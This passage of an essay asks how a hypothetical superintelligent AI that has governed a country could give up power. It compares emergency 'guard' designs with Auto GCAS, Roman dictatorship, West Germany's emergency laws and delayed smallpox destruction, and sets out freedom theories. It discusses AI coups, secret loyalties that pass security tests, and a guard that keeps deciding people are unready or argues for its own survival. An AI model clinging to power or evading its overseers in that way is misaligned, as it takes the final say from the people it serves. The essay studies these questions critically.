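- On the F-16 it has one manoeuvre, a roll to level wings followed by a pull upwards, which engineers verified in advance.

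That last rule is perhaps the most useful. A system that worked out the best escape for each emergency might sometimes do better, but pilots could not predict it and engineers could not check every path it might choose. For the same reasons, the guard in the example country should have a few rehearsed measures, such as closing airports and running vaccine plants, rather than permission to do whatever it thinks will work.

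The designers also took care that the system would not act too soon. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers used the results to define an intervention as acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. A guard that followed this principle would leave a human government almost all the available time to solve the problem. The weakness is that someone has to know when the last safe moment is.

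The guard also needs a rule for when to stop. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the danger signal clears, and "latched" if it keeps control until a separate release condition is met. The rule is easier to write for Auto GCAS, which only has to determine whether the aircraft will clear the hill, than for a pandemic. An unlatched guard might reopen the airports on Tuesday because infections had dipped below the threshold, then close them again on Wednesday. A latched guard could wait for thirty days without a new infection, but if the virus became a permanent mild illness, it might never return control. The drafters would need both a release condition and a time limit that applied even if the condition was never met.

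The system has a good record. Shapiro reports that it made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, and the Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 pilots and 10 F-16s since 2014. The hazard it guards against accounts for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

Even here, people disagree about what counts as a rescue. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one F-22 save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts three. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered on his own. Experts with flight data cannot agree on whether a jet would have crashed, so a country that has just had its airports closed may never agree on whether its doctors could have stopped the outbreak.

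Auto GCAS is also much simpler than an AI guard and uses no machine learning. It protects against a fixed hazard, the ground, while an AI guard may face people who study it for weaknesses. Engineers could test Auto GCAS repeatedly, but nobody can test a guard against a real civilisation-ending catastrophe. Most importantly, the pilot can switch Auto GCAS off. An off switch would make a guard safer for the people it protects, but anyone planning a catastrophe would try to switch the guard off first.

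### A guard that only people can wake

A guard that activates itself does not depend on a working government, and it has no activation key for anyone to steal. But it has to monitor constantly, and any error in its detectors can lead directly to action. If only people can activate the guard, a false alarm leads to action only if they believe it. The AI could also be less active between emergencies, since the health ministry could do the monitoring. But people may be slow to use the key, unable to reach it, or tempted to use it for their own ends.

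*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, explains why that temptation is so dangerous. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove this check. The paper also warns that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that pass every security test, and that a few people could get exclusive access to abilities such as designing weapons or planning a campaign. Whoever held the key to a sleeping guard could have more exclusive access to decisive power than any general has ever had.

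To limit the holder's power, the key should activate the guard without letting anyone command it. If a president used such a key, the guard would close airports and increase vaccine production, but he could not use it as an army. He could still abuse the key, for instance by faking an outbreak a week before an election he expected to lose. The engineers who maintained the guard while it was inactive might also find a way to change whom it obeyed.

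Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, that governments buy such systems from several suppliers, and that auditors look for secret loyalties. For a guard, the key could similarly be divided so that six of nine holders have to agree. As with the detectors, there is a trade-off, because requiring more holders makes a coup harder but also makes it harder to find enough of them alive and reachable in a real emergency. Dividing the key also protects less if the holders aren't independent of each other, as with nine judges appointed by the same president.

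The other remedies apply less well here. Forethought was writing about systems that companies and governments might build in a world with rival developers and working oversight. After an AI gives up governing, there may be no second AI strong enough to check it, and no supplier to buy one from.

A compromise between the two ways of activating a guard could be modelled on Auto GCAS. The guard would announce that its conditions had been met, then act after 48 hours unless six of the nine holders refused. Silence would count as consent, so the guard would still work if an attack had killed the government. A plotter who corrupted a few holders could neither start the guard nor stop it. This looks better than either method alone against a plague, though two days might be too long for some dangers. It is much weaker against tyranny, because a tyrant may well control six of the nine holders before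 the guard makes its announcement.

### Stopping an emergency from becoming permanent

For more than two thousand years, people have tried to create emergency powers that end on time. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Roman Republic did it. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, the heads of government, to name a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, so both had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start a war of conquest. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and according to Ackerman, none stayed past his term.

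The record of the early Roman dictators may not carry over to an AI. Their six-month limit worked while no dictator was stronger than the rest of the republic combined. After the office had fallen out of use, Sulla and then Caesar revived the title with armies behind them and without the limit. An AI with decisive power is stronger than everyone else from the start, so a term limit would bind it only if something other than the threat of force made it comply.

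Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, thought the Roman model unsuited to modern governments and proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" instead. The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, a simple majority of the legislature could extend the emergency for two or three months. The next extension, of two months, would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. At that last stage, any 41 members of a 200-seat parliament could block a further extension. Ackerman expected this to restrain governments from the start, because a president who knew he would soon need the opposition's votes would use his powers more carefully.

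Experience with weaker rules supports him. American presidents can renew a declared emergency by signing an order, and the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* finds that they routinely do so for years or even decades. Congress was supposed to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but ignored this duty for more than forty years. The Brennan Center adds that abuses have been remarkably few, so a badly limited power does not always lead to disaster. Israel has been under a state of emergency since its founding, and a simple majority can renew it every year. *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal became routine and how officials used emergency mechanisms mainly for matters unrelated to national security.

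The escalator still needs changes before it could govern a guard. Ackerman designed it for terrorist attacks that frighten a country without threatening its existence, so ending emergency powers a little early would rarely be fatal. But if an engineered virus were still spreading after eight months, 41 frightened or corrupt members could deactivate the guard. A bare majority is also much too low a threshold for activating it, because two months of decisive power in the wrong hands could end the republic. That is a graver risk than two months of extra police detention, harmful as that can be. The guard should therefore be hard to activate as well as increasingly hard to keep active, even though this makes it slower to help.

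### An ending that depends on people being ready

These rules limit each intervention. The guard's authority as a whole also has to end, whether on a set date or by some other means.

When the United States, Britain and France ended their occupation of West Germany in 1955, they kept certain rights, among them the right to protect their troops there, including during a serious breakdown of public order. Under the treaty, this right had no fixed expiry date and would lapse once the German authorities had similar powers under German law and could deal with such a breakdown themselves.

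This took thirteen years. Many Germans distrusted emergency powers because Hitler had used those in the Weimar constitution to destroy democracy, and amending the new constitution required a two-thirds majority. Parliament passed the emergency laws in May 1968, despite large protests, and the Allies' right lapsed when the laws took effect the following month. Ackerman cites one of the new provisions, which lets a joint committee stand in for both chambers if parliament cannot meet.

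If its power ends when others can replace it, rather than on a fixed date, the protector does not leave too early, and people who want it gone have a reason to build up their own institutions. In West Germany, supporters of the unpopular emergency laws could argue that passing them would end a power that foreign governments held over the country.

It also gives the protector a possible excuse to stay, because it can always conclude that people are not ready. The West German condition left limited room for such an excuse, because anyone could see whether parliament had passed the laws. "The health ministry can contain an engineered outbreak" is a much vaguer standard, and the AI would know more than anyone else about whether the ministry met it. The example country could use a public test instead. Foreign epidemiologists might release a harmless tracer organism three times without warning,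 and the guard's authority over outbreaks would end once the ministry had found and traced all three releases within ten days. A final date would still be needed in case the ministry never passed, though the right date depends on how dangerous the world is.

The comparison with West Germany has limits. The Allies gave up a legal right in 1968, but they kept their troops in the country and remained far stronger than West Germany. They also answered to their own voters and faced a rival superpower, while an AI with decisive power would have neither constraint. Some of the Allies' other powers lasted much longer. They held separate rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole until 1990. Agreements from the late 1960s also let them ask German agencies to carry out surveillance to protect their troops, and Germany cancelled these only in 2013. The drafters in the example country would have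 to list every power they meant to end, including the override codes in the substations, or some could last for decades after the guard was supposed to have ended.

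## The case for complete dismantling

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, imagined a good one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, as quiet as the laws of nature, and vanish when people no longer needed it. He had a personal reason to like this ending. His most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

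Yudkowsky wanted such an AI to vanish in the end, but he would not program this in, because he thought its builders should not write their personal values into it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already described an alternative. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. If it found that people would not want such an AI at all, it would replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky kept his own ideas for a good world out of the design because they were guesses, and because rules of this kind are often harder to take out later than to put in.

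Hanson, the economist who doubted Bostrom's argument about dangerous inventions, objected that this was still, indirectly, Yudkowsky's own value. He thought many people would see an attempt to put the world under it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Washington is a natural comparison for a ruler leaving office, but people could have resisted him if he had tried to stay.

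Yudkowsky's caveat is a problem for an AI that wants to dismantle itself. If it does so because it believes people ought to be independent, it is acting on its own view of how they should live, and nobody can reverse the decision. It should therefore have the people's agreement, but some of them will want it to stay. Three separate arguments might change their minds: people do not govern themselves unless they can fail, any power the AI leaves behind can go wrong, and an AI that stays as a guard may never find a good time to leave.

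### Governing means being able to fail

Suppose the example country's parliament is deciding whether to cut the budget for detecting engineered diseases. Without a guard, the members are deciding how much danger the country will live with. If a guard stands ready to stop any outbreak they miss, the AI has already made that decision, and the members are mostly deciding how much money to save. The AI will also decide the same way whoever wins the next election.

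If an AI gives up governing but keeps the power to intervene in emergencies, people govern themselves roughly as a city council governs a city. The council makes real decisions about schools and roads, but if it fails badly enough the national government takes over, so the council never has the final say on the city's survival. Defenders of dismantling think a whole society should have the final say, even on questions where a mistake would be worst. Their argument is about responsibility, so it would hold even if people stayed as careful as before under the AI's protection. It would also hold if an unused power took away no freedom, though some philosophers think it does.

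One could object that nobody can take responsibility for extinction. A country that loses a war through its own folly can hold an inquiry afterwards, but extinction would leave nobody to hold one, and the dead would include children and everyone who had voted for more caution. It is also hard to see why a rescue should cancel responsibility, since a swimmer who goes out too far has still made her own mistake if a lifeguard pulls her out.

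These are good points, but the swimmer's town hired the lifeguard and can dismiss him. Defenders of dismantling want people to have the final say, and people who can dismiss their protector still have it. Their argument is therefore strong against an AI guard that nobody can remove, but weak against one that people could remove by an ordinary vote. It supports complete dismantling only if a removable guard is not worth having, which may be true, since a faction planning a tyranny would remove the guard first.

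### What can happen to power left behind

Someone who cares little about independence may still want the AI dismantled, because its values could drift or a faction could take control of it. Trigger conditions and time limits reduce these dangers but leave the tools for intervening in place. Override codes for closing airports in a plague would also work during a coup, and hospital records used to detect outbreaks also show whether an opposition leader has cancer.

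The danger lasts as long as the AI keeps the power to intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone captures the guard or that it goes wrong by itself. The chance of this happening at least once is then about 10 per cent over a century and 39 per cent over five.

Dismantling this AI would stop that risk from growing, but would do nothing about the danger from the next one.

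### Who would fill the gap

The main objection to dismantling is that a neighbouring state or an ambitious general might then try to build another governing AI, since after thirty years everyone knows that an AI can govern a country. Whoever succeeded first could hold decisive power, with no guard to stop them. The economist Thomas Schelling raised a very similar objection to abolishing nuclear weapons.

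Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asked why anyone should expect such a world to be safer than one with some nuclear weapons. No country had them in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before the Second World War ended. States that scrapped their weapons would still have the knowledge and the experts. They might also have hidden weapons material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of Schelling's refrigerator. He therefore treated having the bomb as a matter of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one the next day if it decided to.

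In a crisis, each former nuclear power would expect the others to start rebuilding their weapons and would hurry to finish first. The winner could attack the others' laboratories or demand that they surrender. Schelling therefore expected disarmed states to keep plans ready for immediate rearmament, choose targets in advance, and run drills.

Much of this applies to AI. The departing AI would leave behind engineers, chip factories and published research, so the important question is again how soon somebody could build a replacement. If the work would take ten years and an enormous data centre, other states would have time to notice and object. But if somebody could do it in three weeks with a stolen copy of the old AI's software, any quarrel between states could turn into a race. A copy of the software would be as easy to hide as the plutonium in Schelling's freezer. The race might also be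 more dangerous than a nuclear one, because the first state to control a superintelligence might be able to make its lead permanent.

A dismantled AI might in one respect be harder to rebuild than a dismantled nuclear arsenal. Nuclear powers know how to build their weapons because they have done it, but people may never have understood an AI that redesigned itself during thirty years in office. Much of the knowledge needed to rebuild it could disappear with it.

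Schelling's argument is also poor support for keeping a single guard, because he wanted to preserve a quiet balance among several nuclear states that could deter one another. Nobody can deter a guard with decisive power. The closest equivalent to his position would be several AIs of similar strength, controlled by different groups. This arrangement would have its own dangers, and a departing AI could create it only by helping to build its rivals.

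Even for nuclear weapons, Schelling offered scenarios rather than proof, and he complained that he had seen hardly any analysis of such scenarios. He also mentioned a possible remedy, an agreement that all sides would quickly build small arsenals together under inspection. Research published by Brookings (2012) argued that an abolition treaty would need clear rules on when major powers could rearm after a violation. States could likewise agree in advance on how to respond if inspectors found a secret AI project, perhaps by shutting it down together or, failing that, building a rival together. This would make cheating less tempting, but only if inspectors could find the project before it succeeded.

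### Defences that need no ruler

The departing AI could also use its last five years to build protections that keep working without it. It could put air filters in schools and railway stations, design vaccine plants that can switch to a new disease within days, and rebuild substations so that people can run them by hand. It could make tyranny harder by helping people divide control of the courts and the army among bodies that no president can fill with allies.

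The defences against smallpox are a modest example. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, held 2.8 million doses of vaccine in Switzerland in 2018, and four countries had pledged another 27 million. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) puts the world's total stockpile at 600 to 700 million doses. Keeping vaccine in a cold store doesn't require ruling anyone, but someone has to test it regularly, replace it when it weakens and decide who gets it first.

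A defence needs no ruler only if people can understand, repair and remove it. If they cannot understand a filter that the AI designed, they cannot tell whether it still works. If they cannot repair it, it may protect only one generation. If they cannot remove it, the AI is still governing them through its machines. The AI could test whether people can manage the defences by standing aside for the last two of its five years, while it is still there to explain whatever breaks.

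The defences would also have to work against dangers nobody had anticipated. A good air filter can catch a virus no one has seen before, but a stockpile of smallpox vaccine is no use against a grain fungus. Defending would also have to take less time and money than attacking. If one person working at home could make new viruses faster than a country could protect its buildings, filters would not be enough.

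A rival AI is the hardest case, because no filter or stockpile would stop a superintelligence. People would have to find and halt every dangerous project, year after year, which would take inspectors with wide powers of search and probably the threat of force. Someone could deceive or bribe human inspectors, while machines that did the work automatically would amount to a guard left behind by the AI. Dismantling therefore makes most sense if a rival would be slow to build and hard to hide. If someone could build one quickly and in secret, the departing AI would have a serious reason to stay a little longer.

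### A guard that never finds people ready

An AI that stays a little longer can easily end up staying for good. Suppose it does not want power and honestly asks itself each year whether people can manage without it. Leaving a year too early might mean extinction, while staying a year too long seems to do very little harm. So it stays if it has any real doubt, and the next year it faces the same comparison.

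Years without a catastrophe would reduce doubt about the risk only very slowly. If a country goes *n* years without one, that rules out only a yearly risk above roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A century without a catastrophe is therefore consistent with a risk of almost 3 per cent a year, and showing that the risk was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such years.

Even this assumes that the guard had no effect during those years. If it stepped in, people evidently needed it, and even if it only stood by, its presence may have deterred attackers. Drills such as the tracer test for epidemiologists would give better evidence, but only about dangers that somebody had thought to rehearse.

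Yudkowsky's 2004 design has the same problem. He expected people to take over by direct vote once they were "grown enough to handle it", but the AI would use its own model of people to determine when that was. If the model was slightly too strict, the AI could wait forever without breaking any rule.

A fixed end date is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if people keep to it. Governments have been postponing the date for destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus for more than thirty years.

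### The last smallpox stocks

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). WHO's member states declared it eradicated in 1980. By the mid-1980s, all known stocks of the virus were in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in what is now Russia. In 1986 an expert committee recommended destroying the stocks. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) and *Smallpox Eradication* (2006) give the early deadlines. The World Health Assembly in the table is the meeting of WHO's member states.

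| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Experts recommend destruction by the end of 1993 |
| 1994 | Experts propose June 1995 instead |
| 1996 | The Assembly recommends June 1999, after a further decision |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | The Assembly allows "further, temporary, retention" and sets no date |
| 2011 | The Assembly repeats that the laboratories should destroy the virus, but sets no date |
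| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus, with a review by 2029 |

The case for keeping the smallpox virus is partly scientific. In *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, Weinstein (2011) argued that the virus changes the human immune response in ways that scientists were only beginning to understand, and that further study might require the intact virus. He added that laboratories could now recreate smallpox anyway.

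There may also be stocks of smallpox virus that nobody knows about. In 2014, old vials turned up in an American laboratory, and six of them contained live virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* cites those vials and the laboratory synthesis of the related horsepox virus, and calls the proposed destruction pointless. This reasoning is similar to Schelling's argument about plutonium.

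People who want the smallpox virus destroyed worry mainly that it could escape. Asher explains that they also think scientists can continue their research with existing data, including the full genome, and that manufacturers can make vaccines without the live virus. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that the approved research was largely complete and that hostile states might use the official stocks to justify weapons of their own. It adds that once the stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. The vials found in 2014 undermine that last point, because they could have caused an outbreak by accident.

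In early 1998, WHO asked its 191 member states for their views on destroying the smallpox virus. Of the 79 that replied, 74 wanted it destroyed, one was opposed and four were undecided. An expert committee was more divided the following January. Five members favoured destruction by June, two wanted to destroy the virus eventually but review the question in five years, and two wanted to keep it.

Dawn reported a "stormy discussion" at WHO, with Russia and the United States, the two countries that hold the virus, seeking to preserve the samples while others called for their destruction. In 2014, The Independent expected tensions over Ukraine to increase each side's suspicion that the other would secretly keep some.

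The reasons for keeping live smallpox virus also changed. By 2005, WHO's advisers thought that research on vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene sequencing no longer needed it, which left developing antiviral drugs as the main reason to keep it. US regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018. That year, most of the advisers said live virus was still needed to develop drugs, and stressed the value of a second drug that worked differently. They were divided over whether work on diagnostic tests needed live virus after all.

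Campaigners at the People's Health Movement had complained earlier, in *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, that the number of approved projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero as the research neared its end. The US National Academies (2024) wrote that work on better diagnostics, vaccines and treatments required live smallpox virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* now says the virus is kept to prepare for smallpox and to prevent and respond to mpox, a related disease.

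All of this can happen in good faith. Keeping the smallpox virus may even have been the right decision, since new drugs are useful, mpox is a real problem, and WHO's inspectors have repeatedly found the stocks secure. But a government that agreed in 1999 to keep the virus for three more years would have been badly mistaken about how long it would be kept.

The decisions on destroying the smallpox virus made delay easy, because the virus would be kept if governments did nothing. The deadline set in 1996 could take effect only after another decision, and the 2002 resolution put off setting a new date until there was consensus. By contrast, the Allies' right to protect their troops in West Germany lapsed when the German emergency laws took effect, an event that everyone could see. A plan to keep an AI guard "for now" should follow the German model and end automatically unless people agree to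 renew it.

The smallpox comparison has limits. Unlike a virus in a freezer, a guard could protect people and argue for its own survival, so the pressure to keep it would probably be stronger. Other governments can also press Russia and the United States to destroy their stocks, and WHO can inspect them, but nobody could force a guard with decisive power to leave.

Destruction is much easier when the holder is willing. In January 2014, South Africa destroyed its stored fragments of smallpox DNA in front of witnesses, and the live virus found in America that summer was also destroyed after scientists had analysed it. An AI that truly wanted to go would be a willing holder too, but it would have to refuse when frightened people asked it to stay for one more year.

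## Does power that is never used make people unfree?

Suppose the AI agrees to stay on as a guard and then doesn't intervene for a hundred years. It closes no airports, overrules no judges and never sends an override code. People in the example country say what they like, choose their own governments and forget for months at a time that the guard exists. Philosophers disagree about whether the guard has made them any less free.

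### Open doors and a doorkeeper

On the most familiar account, freedom is the absence of interference. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a person's options to doors, and thought she was free in a choice if nobody had closed any of them, including doors she didn't want to use. Unwanted doors count because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. An AI that never uses its power to intervene closes no doors, so on this account it takes away no freedom.

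In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the political philosopher Pettit (2024) adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture. All the doors are open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. People go where they want only because he lets them, so Pettit thinks the doorkeeper controls their choices even if he never shuts a door. Pettit calls his view republican after the Roman Republic, whose writers held that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave.

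In Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it or lying about it. A power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense if its holder is free to use it or not, and the people it affects do not control it. Even a wise and generous decision can be arbitrary.

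An example in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) shows why control matters. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms, so she does not dominate him. If she made him wait because she had decided that he drank too much, she would dominate him, even if she was right.

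Pettit does not think government interference always makes people unfree, because citizens can control a government by voting, going to court, protesting and, in the last resort, resisting it. No protection is perfect, so he suggests an "eyeball test" for whether people have enough. They should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to someone because of that person's power to interfere. Domination comes in degrees, and it matters most when it affects basic liberties such as speech, movement and the choice of work.

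A guard with decisive power can interfere with all of these liberties and suffer little for it, and nobody can stop it. On Pettit's account, it dominates the whole country throughout the century in which it does not intervene.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used this theory to argue that a superintelligent AI would make people unfree even if it cared about them. He began with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. For Sparrow, a kind owner's pet is still a pet. His argument has four steps, as reconstructed by Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*:

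1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So they should not want such an AI to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when doing so was good for people. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if people can resist it.

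Citizens control a government partly because they can overthrow it if its reasons fail to convince them. A superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any such attempt, so people would lack this form of control even if the AI asked them what they wanted and did as they said. If the guard in the example country held a referendum before every intervention, the result would take effect only because the guard chose to follow it.

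An AI built so that it never wants to harm anyone is a harder case for Sparrow, who admits that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would still be subject to its will. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with that limit would count as an agent. He also warns that if the AI's motives could never change, any mistake in its idea of what was good for people would be permanent.

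Luck answers the doubt about agency well. Most people cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents.

But Sparrow may have conceded too much by allowing that an AI unable to act against people's interests would leave them free. Such an AI would still have to decide what their interests were. It might close the airports for their own good even though most of them thought the danger was exaggerated. Luck quotes Pettit's view that someone who imposes his own interpretation of another person's interests dominates that person, and even an AI incapable of malice could do this every day.

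Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. People could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and he expects them to pander to it as cats and dogs do to their owners. Whether they would is a factual question, but they would fail Pettit's version of the test if they had good reason to pander, even if they did not.

Sparrow concluded that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. That advice comes too late for a country that an AI has already governed for thirty years, but his reasoning still applies to how the AI should give up governing. If it stops giving orders but keeps the power to give them, people have more room to act, but in his view they are still not free. He accepts, however, that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets. So even if he is right that people are unfree while an AI keeps the power to intervene, its protection may be worth the loss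 of freedom.

### God, aliens and parents

Luck replies by putting God in place of the AI. God's goodness would not prevent domination, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, not even one who has never intervened in the world and never will. People who hope that God exists have to reject one of the argument's premises.

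A God who never acts closely resembles a dormant guard, but a republican can resist the comparison in several ways. People may hope for God because they want justice or a life after death, and think these worth some loss of freedom. God is also good by definition in Luck's argument, while people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Finally, nobody can ask God to give up omnipotence, but a departing AI can give up at least some of its power.

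Luck himself would change the first premise. He thinks people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He supports this by comparing two possible futures in which a decadent humanity plans to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to it. In one, humanity's own AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack.

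Luck is right that the second future is plainly better. But in his story humanity as a whole is about to commit the atrocity, so the people living under the AI's power are the ones who need stopping. In the example country, a few people might release a virus, and the guard would hold power over millions of others to stop those few. Those millions might have a fair complaint, even though the attackers would not. Luck also stipulates that the AI acts for the right reasons, but people in the country could not guarantee that.

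Luck has another alien example, a civilisation so advanced that it could interfere with humans whenever it liked, and so good that it would do so only when it was right. He finds something suspect in hoping that no such civilisation exists. Its members' lives might be valuable in themselves, so one can agree with him and still wish that it had no power over humans. A departing AI could perhaps continue to exist without such power by staying on as an adviser after people had removed its override codes and robots, though a superintelligence might find other ways to get what it wanted.

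Luck's last comparison is with parents. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because without it children would lose good care and intimacy. She wants parents to use the least dominating arrangement they can. Luck uses the case only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, and does not claim that adults are like children.

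A parent's power normally ends when the child grows up, and in most countries a court can remove a cruel parent much sooner. The comparison therefore supports a guard with an end date and someone to supervise it. Gheaus's standard also supports this, because it holds that if two guards would protect people equally well, people should keep the one they control more. Defenders of a discretionary guard would have to show that it protects people better, as they try to do with the argument from unlisted dangers.

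Luck claims only that losing freedom to the right sort of agent is not necessarily bad. He is not especially confident that a friendly AI would be that sort of agent.

### If capacity is enough, is anyone free?

Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks Pettit's theory implies far too much. He imagines a slave with three kind masters who leave him in peace. No master could interfere with him single-handedly, but any two could together. Simpson argues that the masters still dominate the slave, because he can do as he wants only with their joint permission and would be wise to keep them happy.

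Everybody is in a similar position. Simpson describes a village in India where the upper castes once attacked Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, for using the communal well. The villagers have since come to believe that caste is wrong, and a Dalit now draws water without fear. But only the villagers' moral beliefs keep him safe, and Pettit holds that the good intentions of the powerful do not make anyone free. By that standard, the villagers still dominate him. Even kings and generals are dominated in this sense, because enough people acting together could overpower them.

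Denying that an unorganised crowd has any power would undermine Pettit's own theory, because he relies on citizens to restrain the state by being ready to resist it, if necessary by revolution, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson argues that nobody is free whether or not citizens have this power together. If they have it, they also have the power to attack any one of their number. If they don't, nothing stops the state from dominating them.

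Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people have a power together only if they are already in a position to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and two of them would like to. These two don't dominate her unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a decent society they will probably never learn that they want the same thing, because it is risky to ask a neighbour to join in an assault.

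A white customer who ordered a Black visitor out of a café in the early twentieth-century American South, by contrast, knew that the other white customers would back him. Because they shared this expectation, they dominated the visitor even if nobody spoke. Citizens in a healthy democracy similarly expect one another to help resist an abusive government, but not to help attack somebody at random. Lovett and Pettit can therefore say that Simpson's villagers no longer dominate the Dalit, because the villagers have lost the shared expectation that made an attack possible.

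This is a good reply, but it makes the theory less appealing. Lovett and Pettit say the three masters would not dominate the slave until they could act together. They concede that he might have reason to fear them before then, because they could so easily reach an agreement. So a person can be free of domination and still be wise to flatter the people around him, although escaping the need for flattery was one of the theory's main attractions.

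None of this excuses the AI, because it can act without anyone's agreement. If Lovett and Pettit are right, the guard dominates people in a way their neighbours do not, and people would be freer without it.

Simpson instead gives up the rule that only outside control can protect freedom, and returns to an older republican view that freedom also depends on the virtue of one's fellow citizens. If their good character can help make people free, perhaps an AI's can too. But the guard could overthrow a decent state after a single change of mind, whereas many citizens would have to turn bad at once to do so, and the rest could resist them.

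### Kolodny's challenge

The philosopher Niko Kolodny attacked the republican theory again in a 2023 book. Pettit's draft paper *Domination and Subordination* (2026) summarises Kolodny's objections and answers them. Kolodny complains that republicans worry about what happens in a merely possible world where the powerful behave badly. Like Simpson, he also thinks their theory makes domination inescapable, because other people might always band together.

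Pettit answers that it is possible *for* the doorkeeper to shut the door now, because he is standing beside it, while it is only possible *that* a stranger will one day get the job. Pettit thinks people have reason to object to the doorkeeper's power, however unlikely he is to use it, because he already has it. They should worry about the stranger only in proportion to the chance that he gets the job.

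Kolodny also objects that any group strong enough to restrain the state could harm an individual simply by letting the state harm him. Pettit compares the citizens to drivers who follow the rules of the road. The drivers together prevent collisions, but they have no joint plan to attack cyclists or to all abandon the rules at once.

These answers deal fairly well with the charge that domination is everywhere, but they do less to show that unused power is bad in itself. Someone could accept the whole distinction and still think the only thing wrong with a kindly doorkeeper is the risk that he might change.

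The distinction helps in comparing an AI that stays as a guard with one that dismantles itself. A guard can interfere with people now. If the AI dismantles itself, somebody might build another, but until then no AI dominates anyone. Still, a republican need not always favour dismantling. Lovett and Pettit want institutions that make freedom from domination as probable as possible, so if a ruthless general would probably build a new AI within ten years, a republican might reluctantly keep the old one while people prepared.

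Kolodny's own concern is subordination, by which he means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes it, a difference in power amounts to subordination only if the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker one submits to it, perhaps out of fear or gratitude. Subordination is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Only a human being can stand above another in this way. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to say that a person ranks below a collective body such as a state, though she may rank below its officials.

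### How the theories judge each choice

The table applies Kolodny's and Pettit's views to a retired AI, a case neither of them discussed. It assumes that people know about the guard.

| Choice | Non-interference | Non-domination (Pettit) | Non-subordination (Kolodny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary backstop | Small loss between emergencies | People are unfree | Perhaps no loss, since the AI is not a person |
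| Limit the AI sets on itself | Small loss if it will probably keep to it | People are unfree unless the limit disables it | Perhaps no loss |
| Limit people can enforce | Small loss between emergencies | People can be free if they control the terms | Depends on the officials who enforce it |
| Guard only people can wake | Depends on how likely the key-holders are to misuse it | Depends on who controls the key-holders | The key-holders may rank above everyone else |
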